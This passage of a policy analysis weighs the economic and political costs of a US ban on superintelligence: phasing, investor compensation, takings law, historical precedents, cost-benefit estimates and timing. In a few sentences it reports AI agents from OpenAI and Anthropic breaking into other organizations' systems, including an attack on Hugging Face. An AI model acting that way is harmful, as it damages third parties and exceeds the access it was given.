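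This helps explain why Sacks's contrast between unpopular AI and popular growth may have persuaded so few voters. People can welcome growth in general without feeling that AI has brought them any. There is little direct evidence on how many voters credit AI for growth, so the midterms can't settle the question.

Voters who give AI no credit for economic growth could still punish politicians for losses caused by a ban. Someone who never thought about why her retirement account was growing would still notice a 20% fall, and the ban's opponents would spend heavily to tell her that the ban caused it. The midterms showed how people vote when future projects are threatened and share prices are high, not how they would vote after a law had already put people out of work. Wall Street analysts interviewed by CBS News expected the results to make data centers slower and more expensive to build without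 stopping construction, so even the new governors' voters may not feel much economic pain.

### What it would take to block a ban outright

Opponents can block a ban without a majority. Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to reach a debate, so 41 can stop one. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 are always enough to defeat it. A president can also veto a bill, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A ban that most Americans wanted could therefore fail if economic exposure worried enough senators or the president.

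Whether a ban would lose politicians votes depends on how strongly each side feels, which polls measure less well than how many people are on each side. Suppose that 100 million people vote and that 55 million of them own shares that have fallen since a ban. If 40% of those owners blame the ban, and one in 20 of the people who blame it switches sides as a result, politicians who support the ban lose 1.1 million votes. If 64 million voters favor the ban and one in 50 of them switches sides to reward it, those politicians gain 1.28 million votes, slightly more than they lost. If 80% of the owners blamed the ban, the loss would be 2.2 million votes, far more than the gain. These rates are invented, but modest changes in them decide whether the ban wins or loses votes.

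Economic exposure would rule out a ban completely only if every version strong enough to be useful caused a large loss, enough voters or donors connected that loss with the law, and the politicians able to block the ban feared those people more than they feared voters who wanted protection from AI. These conditions would also have to hold after an election changed who held office and after an AI accident frightened the public.

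Economic exposure to AI investment could plausibly push a nervous senator to postpone a vote on a ban until after the next election, or to insist on a higher compute threshold and an exemption for models already on sale. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

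## Phasing, compensation and earlier bans on valuable industries

Congress could address the economic cost of a ban without postponing the vote. It could phase the ban in, let owners use their data centers for other work, support the economy with public spending, or pay investors for their losses. Some of these measures would reduce the loss, while others would only shift it to taxpayers or to a later year.

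### Introducing a ban in stages

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute comes with a six-stage path toward it, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. In the first stage, the United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and start tracking chips. In the second, they exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems and notify each other before large training runs. In the third, they negotiate a limit on AI training and test ways to verify it, and in the fourth, the limit takes effect. After that, researchers work out how to build superintelligence safely before anyone builds it.

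The first three stages would not stop any training runs, so they would directly cost companies very little. Scher and colleagues do not set dates for the stages or propose payments to investors. They designed the sequence mainly to build trust between governments, though they also hope that cheap early steps can begin before there is political support for expensive ones.

Phasing in a ban would help builders and lenders more than shareholders. If data-center orders fell over three years instead of one, electricians would have longer to find other customers. But share prices would adjust as soon as investors believed the law would take effect. If investors expect a future model to earn $10 billion a year for 20 years, those profits are worth about $125 billion today at an interest rate of 5%. A ban that starts in five years lets the company keep the first five years of profits, worth $43 billion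 today. Shareholders still lose about 65% of the value when the law passes.

A delay also gives developers time to make the progress that lawmakers want to prevent. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. After three years at that pace, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. To keep capability at the level an immediate ban would have allowed, the limit would have to start at about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. A slower ban therefore costs investors a little less but exposes everyone to more risk, unless negotiators lower the limit to compensate.

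### Moving data centers to permitted work

Under the draft treaty, owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Data centers with the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100 chips could stay where they are if they had suitable security and monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100s would have to move their chips to a manageable number of monitored sites. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million, so the rule could affect universities and start-ups as well as large technology companies.

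Scher and colleagues don't say who would pay for the equipment or the moves. If owners had to pay, small ones would probably pay the most relative to their size. Governments could cover these expenses for far less than compensating shareholders would cost. But owners would still lose money if the freed chips stood idle or drove down the price of AI services.

The treaty has the same weakness as Plan A. The chips would still exist, so a country could break the agreement and quickly resume work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

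### Supporting the rest of the economy

After a ban, Congress could add public spending to any interest-rate cuts by the Federal Reserve. The government could build power lines or housing with the workers, steel and credit that the ban would free. Offsetting the year's loss would take about $183 billion of new demand in the mild case described earlier and about $780 billion in the severe case. Taxpayers would later repay what the government borrowed for this spending, and savers would earn less interest after the rate cuts.

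This support might arrive too late. Power lines need permits, and a laid-off electrician can't wait two years for a project to begin. More spending could also raise inflation and make rate cuts less likely. Congress sets the Fed's goals but not interest rates, so a senator can't promise cheaper loans in the bill.

Public spending also wouldn't do much to restore the value of retirement accounts. It would protect jobs, which may matter more to most households, but people who lost money on shares would still have a reason to blame the ban.

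### Paying investors

The summary of the most prominent ban proposed in Congress mentions no compensation for investors. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced the bill on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. The summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

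The government could not afford to compensate everyone. In the mild case, households would lose $8 trillion on their shares, more than the federal government spends in a year. Compensating only the shareholders of AI developers would cost less, but if a ban wiped out 70% of Anthropic's first-day market value, its shareholders alone would lose about $910 billion. The cheapest scheme would refund money already spent on equipment that has become useless and pay nothing for profits investors had hoped for.

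Taxpayers would have to fund any of these compensation schemes. Because the richest tenth of households own most shares, people with little savings would be paying wealthier people, some of them foreigners. Voters who dislike bailouts might dislike this even more.

According to Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones has suggested taxing GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, to fund safety research. A similar tax could make the industry pay for its own compensation, but it would raise money slowly. Even a 5% tax on everything the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 would raise only about $37 billion.

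A promise of compensation could also encourage companies to build more of what the government wants to stop. Suppose a data center for training costs $10 billion. It will be worth $12 billion if there is no ban and $4 billion if there is one, and investors put the chance of a ban at 30%:

| | Expected value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 = $9.6 billion | Don't build |
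| Government refunds any loss on the $10 billion | 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 10 = $11.4 billion | Build |

The refund lets investors keep their gains while taxpayers cover their losses. Congress could avoid this by paying only for equipment that companies ordered before a fixed date, preferably one before lawmakers announced the scheme.

### When US law requires compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". When the government seizes land for a road, it starts the legal case and accepts that it owes the owner money. A company that lost money because of a ban would instead have to sue and argue that the law had in effect taken its property. Vann (2023) explains in *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* that such claims against the federal government usually go to the Court of Federal Claims,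 which can award money but generally can't block a law. If investors won there, taxpayers would compensate them and the ban would stay in force.

Courts treat seizing property differently from restricting its use. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) argued that a separate plan by Sanders to take stock in AI companies would violate the Fifth Amendment. But when Kansas banned brewing beer in the 1880s, the Supreme Court held in Mugler v. Kansas that the state owed a brewer nothing, because it had only stopped him from using his property in a way the state considered harmful. The Court also refused compensation to the owners of gold mines that the government closed during the Second World War.

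In Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state must pay a landowner when a regulation destroys all of the land's value, unless older principles of property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. South Carolina had barred the owner of two beachfront lots from building on them, and the trial court found that this made them worthless. If some value remains, judges weigh the size of the loss, whether the law upset investors' reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. A program that spreads burdens for the common good is less likely to count as a taking than a physical invasion of property, according to FindLaw's *Regulatory Takings*.

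On these rules, a data-center owner who could still run existing models would have a weak claim, because the building and chips would keep much of their value, so allowing other uses could save the government money in court. A developer would have a stronger claim if the government destroyed its finished model. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that trade-secret law is often the only legal protection for what AI companies create, including the numbers inside a trained model. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, but it is unclear whether the rule about total losses applies to property other than land. Two judges disagreed on that question in the only case where a court struck down a whole law for taking trade secrets.

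Investors' expectations are just as hard to judge. The government could argue that anyone who bought AI shares after the industry's own leaders had warned of catastrophe should have expected strict regulation. Investors could reply that the president had promised never to stifle AI and had encouraged them to build. The government could also rely on the exceptions Musser describes for emergencies and public health. Those exceptions suit a fire or an epidemic, but no court has decided whether they cover superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet.

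Inspections could lead to further claims. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that letting union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a taking. The same decision made an exception for ordinary safety inspections, and that exception would help the government defend inspectors' access to data centers.

In an early test, a company with rights to buy 800 acres in Hill County, Texas, is seeking $100 million, arguing that the county's one-year moratorium on new data centers made those rights worthless. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) suggests that the company's strongest argument may be that Texas counties have no power to impose a moratorium, which would be irrelevant to a law passed by Congress. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium at Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Foreign investors may have better protection under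 investment treaties than Americans have under the Constitution.

Other parts of constitutional and administrative law may cause a ban more trouble. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of proposals to constrain dangerous AI, identifies the limits on censoring research before publication as the main obstacle to classifying that research. The main obstacle to requiring approval for new AI systems is the procedures federal agencies must follow to write rules.

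### Four earlier cases

Governments have shut down or restricted valuable activities before, with very different arrangements for the people who lost money:

| | What was at stake | Terms | Payment | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slavery | About 800,000 enslaved people, whom officials valued at £45 million | Abolition, followed by forced "apprenticeship" | £20 million to owners, nothing to the enslaved | 1833 to 1838 |
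| Ozone-depleting chemicals | US goods and services worth about $28 billion a year, by industry's estimate | Gradual cuts, then a ban | A fund for poorer countries, now over $4 billion | 1987 to 1996 in rich countries, 2010 in poorer ones |
| German coal | More than a third of the country's electricity in 2018 | Plant closures by 2038 | €4.35 billion to owners of lignite plants, up to €40 billion for coal regions | 18 years from the 2020 law |
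| US business closures | Nearly 4% of GDP lost in the pandemic | Temporary state orders | About $800 billion in mostly forgiven loans to small businesses, plus aid to households | Days to impose, months to lift |

Parliament paid British slave owners £20 million under the 1833 abolition act because the owners had the power to obstruct it. Many sat in Parliament or had friends there. The payment equaled about 40% of the government's annual spending, and the Treasury borrowed most of it. Owners also received up to 45 hours a week of unpaid labor from the people they had enslaved, under apprenticeships that protests helped end early. The act also passed because a mass campaign in Britain and a large revolt in Jamaica had made slavery harder to defend, and electoral reform in 1832 had weakened the owners in Parliament.

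The moral question was entirely different from the one about AI, but Britain's settlement with slave owners shows that compensation can go to the people best able to block a law rather than those with the strongest claim to compensation. A similar bargain after a superintelligence ban might pay founders and large shareholders but give laid-off construction workers nothing. It would also be harder to arrange, because British officials handled about 46,000 claims, while tens of millions of Americans own shares. Forty percent of the federal budget is about $2.8 trillion, enough to buy out Anthropic's shareholders twice over but far less than the $8 trillion that households would lose in the mild case.

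The Montreal Protocol was acceptable mainly because substitutes were available. The 1987 treaty restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and could sell the replacements. Rich countries didn't have to compensate their producers, and the United States taxed CFCs from 1990. There was also measured evidence of the danger, as British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments first agreed to halve consumption, then moved to a full ban as the evidence and the substitutes improved.

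Existing AI is a partial substitute for superintelligence. A company that wants software to answer customers' questions can buy today's models, often from the same developers that a ban would restrict. But those models can't replace the gains that someone hoped for from superintelligence when they bought Anthropic shares. Scientists also can't measure the risk of superintelligence the way they measured ozone, although OpenAI's agents did real damage at Hugging Face in July 2026.

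Germany made its coal exit acceptable with long delays and generous payments. Owners of hard-coal plants submitted bids stating how much they would accept to close. The maximum price fell over time, so an owner who held out for more risked getting nothing. Owners of lignite plants, which burn a cheaper and dirtier coal, negotiated fixed sums instead. The European Commission opened an investigation in 2021 because it doubted the sums were justified. Rising carbon prices were already making the plants less profitable, so taxpayers may have paid for profits that the owners would never have earned.

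This combination would be much less suitable for superintelligence. Coal was a declining business with about 20,000 direct jobs in lignite, while AI investors expect decades of growth and would want to be compensated for losing it. Several companies also hope to build superintelligence long before an 18-year phase-out would end. A staged AI ban could also be loosened or sped up after it was agreed, as Germany's plan was. In 2022 the government brought coal plants back into service after Russia cut gas supplies, but it also agreed with the energy company RWE to bring the end of lignite power in western Germany forward to 2030.

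In 2020, Americans accepted a sudden economic loss because the danger was evident. The Senate passed a $2.2 trillion relief package by 96 votes to none. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats the output lost in the pandemic as, in effect, spending to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. But governments ordered only part of that loss. Goolsbee and Syverson (2021), in *Fear, lockdown, and diversion*, used mobile-phone data to compare neighboring areas with different rules. They found that legal restrictions explained only a small part of the fall in visits to businesses, and that most people stayed away because they feared the disease.

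Fear would probably not drive customers away from AI as it drove them away from shops in the pandemic, because using a chatbot does not expose them to the dangers of superintelligence. A serious AI accident could change that, and it might also make lawmakers willing to borrow as freely as they did in 2020. But people in 2020 expected shops and restaurants to reopen within months, whereas nobody could say when a ban on superintelligence would end. Government spending might work better after a ban than it did in the pandemic, since workers could take new jobs without risking infection.

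The legal costs of 2020 also took years to emerge. That September, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, stopped landlords from evicting many tenants, and the order remained generally in effect for nearly a year. Prost (2024), the judge who wrote the appeals court's majority opinion, recounts that landlords sued for compensation. A lower court dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived it, according to *Federal Circuit Issues Important Takings Decision on Eviction Moratorium*, by the law firm Jenner & Block. The firm's *Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing in Takings Case on Eviction Moratorium* reports that the court refused to reconsider in June 2025. The landlords argued that the order had physically taken their property, which would be harder to argue about a limit on training. Even so, a government that imposes an emergency ban could still be facing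 claims for compensation five years later.

### How much is it worth spending?

Jones calculated how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from the $10 million at which federal agencies typically value a life when writing safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

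How much of that to spend depends on how well the money works. Jones expresses the best share of GDP to spend, s, like this:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

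His full model is more optimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. It assumes a 1% risk of extinction that arrives once, after ten years. Unlimited spending could cut that risk by half, and spending one full year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Optimal spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if even unlimited spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

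Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. These results give no weight to future generations. According to Gilson's summary, Jones recommends spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

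These figures are much larger than the estimated losses from a fall in AI spending and share prices, which were 0.6% of GDP in the mild case and 2.5% in the severe one. But Jones assumes that AI development continues and asks how much to spend on making it safer. A ban might remove more of the risk than safety research could, but it would give up some of AI's benefits, a loss his calculation doesn't include.

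His value of life can still be used to ask how much safer a ban would have to make people to justify its cost. With GDP at about $86,000 per person, the answers are:

| What the ban costs | Cost per person | Reduction in the risk of death that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild case, for one year | $516 | 0.005 percentage points |
| Severe case, for one year | $2,150 | 0.02 points |
| Ten years without the AI gains Acemoglu expects | About $7,100 | 0.07 points |
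| Ten years without the AI gains Goldman Sachs expects | About $74,000 | 0.74 points |

The last two rows overstate the losses from a narrow ban, because existing AI would still provide some of the gains counted as lost. They also leave out losses after the tenth year and any lives that better AI might have saved. Those lives could matter a great deal, since Jones found in an earlier paper that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI both sped up growth and reduced mortality.

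If the chance of extinction is 10–20%, as Hinton estimates, a ban that removed a tenth of that risk would justify even the largest cost in the table. If the risk is 0.1%, no ban would be worth that cost, though an effective one could still be worth a recession. The benefit also depends on whether the United States can act alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A ban that just changed who built superintelligence might save very few lives, however much it cost Americans.

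### Worth the cost but too costly to vote for

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments can't ask people alive today to make extreme sacrifices for future generations. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which they believe already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's calculation fits that advice, because it counts only the lives of people who can vote or soon will be able to.

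Yet a policy that passes his test can still end a politician's career, because some people lose far more than others. The $2,150 in the severe case is an average. If share prices halved, a 60-year-old with $250,000 in an index fund would lose $125,000, while a neighbor with no shares might lose only a few hours of paid work. Both would get the same benefit, a slightly lower chance of dying in a disaster that neither would see if the policy worked. The 60-year-old could agree that human lives are worth $10 million each and still vote against a senator whose policy had halved her savings.

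Compensation could spread the losses from a ban among all taxpayers, but it would only reassure the people facing those losses if they believed before the vote that the money would come. A promise by Congress to spend money in future years is less binding than a contract, so a promise to pay over ten years might not reassure them. Britain dealt with this problem in 1833 by putting £20 million of compensation for slave owners in the same law that abolished slavery.

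## Whether the obstacle grows with time

A senator who thinks supporting a ban in 2027 would lose too many votes could wait until it would lose fewer. Several forecasters expect AI investment to slow or fall by 2028, and a ban would do less damage to an economy that earns less from building data centers. But businesses will probably rely on AI more by then, and developers will have had longer to train dangerous models.

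### What gets harder to undo

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He puts economic exposure under "societal dependence and public support", which he rates as difficult to reverse, whereas he considers the influence of AI companies reversible. He doesn't defend the two ratings separately, but the difference is plausible. A new Congress can ignore lobbyists whom the last one listened to, and a company whose shares have collapsed has less to spend on campaigns. But a hospital that has reorganized its record-keeping around an AI model might need years to go back, especially if the clerks who knew the old system have left. Barnett also expects company influence to make dependence worse. Lobbying that delays a ban gives businesses more time to build AI into their work.

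He rates better training methods as a worse problem than economic exposure, and almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget them. His estimates of the yearly saving in training computation range from threefold, the figure Scher and colleagues cite, to sixtyfold. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 in about four years at the slowest rate, or a little over a year at the fastest.

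He gives the same rating to the creation of a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. The leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would have to watch how companies run models as well as how they train them, and exempting existing models from a ban would be harder.

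### Building AI and using it

An electrician who wires data centers depends on companies continuing to build them. An insurer that processes claims with an AI model needs that model to stay available, but might not notice if construction stopped.

Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by around 10% in 2028, while AI use keeps spreading and raises American productivity by about 1% a year for several years (Ma 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). After five years at that rate, AI use would account for about 5% of GDP, or $1.6 trillion a year. That is more than six times the $240 billion of output that the economy would lose directly if AI investment stopped. On Acemoglu's much lower forecast, AI use would account for about $230 billion a year after five years, roughly the same as that loss.

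A ban would threaten the gains businesses already get from AI only if it took away the models they use. If Congress banned new training in 2027, an insurer could keep its existing model. By 2031 the insurer might have switched to a newer model that regulators considered dangerous, and a ban passed then might force it to stop using that model. Delay therefore raises the economic cost of a ban mainly by making it more likely that the ban will have to cover models in daily use.

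Wider use could also change public opinion. Barnett thinks medical breakthroughs or AI companions could win support for further development, while job losses or misuse could turn people against it. Hope of future benefits can be enough to create support, and leaving today's models in use would not reassure people who are waiting for better ones. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that a user who said he had terminal lung cancer asked Ansari to reconsider her call for a ban because AI research might save him.

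### Spending may fall without a ban

Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that AI capital spending will slow in 2027 and that the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions will become the main way to steady the economy. Redwood expects investment to rise more slowly in 2027 and then fall. JPMorgan's economists expect "only a benign moderation" in AI-related spending that year, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*, while Bank of America's warn that a bust would raise the risk of recession.

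The pessimists doubt that AI companies can earn enough to justify the spending. Redwood calculates that annual AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030, or 78% a year for four years. Her colleague Stephen Brown told CBS News that the major AI companies would need $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s, which he called "very unlikely". Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data-center owners need $8.5 trillion through 2030 to cover their announced spending, their financing costs and a 12% return. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $200 billion in 2026 to $2 trillion in 2030, the total over those years would be only about $4.3 trillion. Gartner's test is strict because it counts only revenue through 2030, and many of the data centers will keep earning money long after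 that.

Redwood accepts that tenfold growth is possible, but says it would mean AI displacing existing businesses and workers far faster than it does now. A lasting boom could therefore cause the job losses that Barnett thinks might turn the public against AI.

Higher interest rates make AI spending harder to finance. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% in September 2026 for the first time since 2007, according to NDTV. It had slipped to 4.82% by 25 November, but Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG still blamed high rates for falling confidence in how companies were funding the expansion, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). Weaker borrowers pay far more than the government. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, were yielding almost 18%, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*.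 At that rate, borrowing another $1 billion would cost about $180 million a year in interest.

In August, Torsten Slok of Apollo warned that the Nasdaq 100 could fall by as much as 50% if investors decided that the spending would not pay off. On 25 November the index was briefly 20% below its October record, and it would have had to lose more than a third of its value from there to be down by half. Most falls stop well before that. Chris Larkin of the broker E*Trade said in NDTV Profit's *Nasdaq 100 Has Worst Week Since 2020 On AI Drama* that only five of the 15 corrections (usually falls of at least 10%) since 1983 had turned into bear markets (usually falls of at least 20%).

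Politics contributed to the November falls even without a ban. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked a 4.4% drop in the S&P 500 to the midterm votes against data centers. CNA partly attributed the later rout to the prospect of more regulation under the Democrats. The threat of restrictions can evidently cost savers money well before Congress passes any. The losses did not make the Democrats drop the subject, judging by the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, published on 4 December 2026.

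### After a crash

A ban would destroy less wealth if it came after a crash. The invented AI developer described earlier was worth $1,000 billion, of which $700 billion was expected profit from future AI. If a crash halved that expected profit, a complete ban on new models would cost shareholders $350 billion instead of $700 billion. They would already have lost the other $350 billion in the crash, and would have blamed someone other than the ban's supporters for it. The industry would also have less money for lobbying.

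Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that Democrats could build a lasting majority after an AI crash if they refused to rescue the industry. Refusing a rescue is easier than passing a ban because Congress only has to do nothing, but public anger at the industry could also help supporters of a ban.

However, a crash could make politicians more protective of the AI investment that remained. Laid-off builders would have few other jobs to go to, so a ban would do more harm for each data center it canceled than it would during a boom. A president trying to revive investment would be reluctant to forbid some of it. A ban might also seem less urgent once AI had disappointed investors, although an unprofitable model can still be dangerous.

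Bankrupt cloud companies might sell their chips cheaply to many small buyers, which would make the chips much harder to track. If a hyperscaler bought them all, tracking would become easier.

Nvidia's troubles in November suggest how President Trump might react to a crash. The company had lost $1.5 trillion in market value by the Friday before its board reinstated Jensen Huang, according to the Financial Times, cited in Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?*. The board acted under pressure from Trump. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang’s bail-out will not be the AI boom’s last* interprets his intervention as a bailout meant to save the stock market, and predicts more. Trump also said Huang was essential to keeping America's lead over China, so share prices may not have been his only reason. Still, since he intervened at Nvidia while its shares were falling, he is unlikely to sign a law that would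 lower share prices across the industry.

### The dispute over bailouts

Politicians were arguing about rescuing AI companies a year before the November falls. In early November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for the borrowing behind data centers. She withdrew the remark within a day, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees. Opponents of bailouts still quote her remark. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from the political action committee The People United, presents it as proof that the industry wants a rescue.

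David Sacks replied at the time that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five leading AI developers and others would replace any that failed. That is compatible with his recession warning later that month, reported by Asianet Newsable, if he thinks the economy needs the industry but not any particular company. His argument for letting one company fail doesn't apply to a ban, which would stop all of the developers at once.

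In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly dismissed the idea that the boom posed "systemic" risks, according to *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026). *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Townhall, 2026) reports that when Trump suggested the government might buy part of Nvidia, Bessent answered that the company did not need government aid.

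Opponents of bailouts come from both parties. Horowitz, a conservative, compares AI rescues to the bank bailouts that helped create the Tea Party movement. Progressive House Democrats have drafted a resolution that would refuse failing AI companies "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support", according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*.

Regulatory support can help an industry without giving it money. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, borrow the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash or loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules. They classify a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November as a covert bailout, along with a White House request on 12 November that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Calling every favorable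 rule a bailout makes the term too broad, and a permitting bill can have other purposes. But the liability request came while investors were selling AI shares and only months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. If a deeper crash led to more help of this kind, regulation would loosen just when supporters of a ban hoped to tighten it.

A federal stake in Nvidia would give the government a direct financial reason to oppose a ban. The government already owns shares in 41 companies, including about 10% of Intel, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Nvidia was worth roughly $4 trillion after Huang's return, so a 10% stake would have been worth about $400 billion. A ban that halved the share price would have cost taxpayers $200 billion. Trump told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" to take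 a stake, but he had not raised the idea with Nvidia, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

A rescue could also help supporters of a ban if Congress attached conditions to it. A company that needed federal loans to survive could hardly refuse to let inspectors monitor its chips.

### Four moments for a ban

| When a ban passes | Economic cost | Political cost | Risk of acting too late |
|---|---|---|---|
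| During the boom | Largest fall in share values, but workers can find other jobs | High, because voters would blame the ban for the whole fall | Lowest |
| After a gradual slowdown | Lower, if existing models can stay in use | Moderate, with less investment to lose and no slump | Higher, after years of further research |
| After a crash | Smaller additional loss, in an economy less able to absorb it | Uncertain, with anger at AI companies but fear of a second blow | Depends on how soon the crash comes and whether research slows |
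| After an AI disaster | Possibly the largest, if governments must shut down existing models | Probably lowest | Highest |

Unless a catastrophe comes first, a ban would probably cost the economy least during a gradual slowdown in AI investment. But Redwood doesn't expect investment to fall until 2028, and by then businesses might depend on models that a ban would have to cover.

American politics may force supporters of a ban to wait anyway. The House and Senate versions of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act were still in committee after the midterms, and both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Their supporters can reintroduce them, but unless Trump changes his mind or Congress overrides his veto, no federal ban can become law before his term ends in January 2029. If Redwood is right, AI investment will have fallen by then, and a ban will halt less construction.

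Waiting for a disaster is the most dangerous choice, because the first serious one might be impossible to contain. A smaller incident may not be enough to change the law. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems in 2026, the White House settled for a voluntary promise from the companies to police themselves.

### Keeping the option open

Barnett says nobody can tell in advance when a ban will become impossible, so he recommends cheap measures now that would let governments impose one later:

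- Governments would find out where AI chips are and require new ones to report their location securely in order to work.
- Export controls on chipmaking equipment would keep production in a few factories that inspectors could watch.
- Public money would pay for technology that can tell training from ordinary use, even if another government tries to defeat it.
- Developers would report their models' abilities and any incidents, perhaps to inspectors based permanently at the companies.
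- The United States and China would exchange information about their data centers and most capable systems.

None of these measures would cancel a data center, so the direct economic cost should be small. They could still lower share prices slightly if investors saw them as preparation for a ban.

Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and having them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead, because a few big data centers are easier to monitor than thousands of small ones. The political drawback is that this would send more business to the cloud companies, which would then have more money to lobby against a ban.
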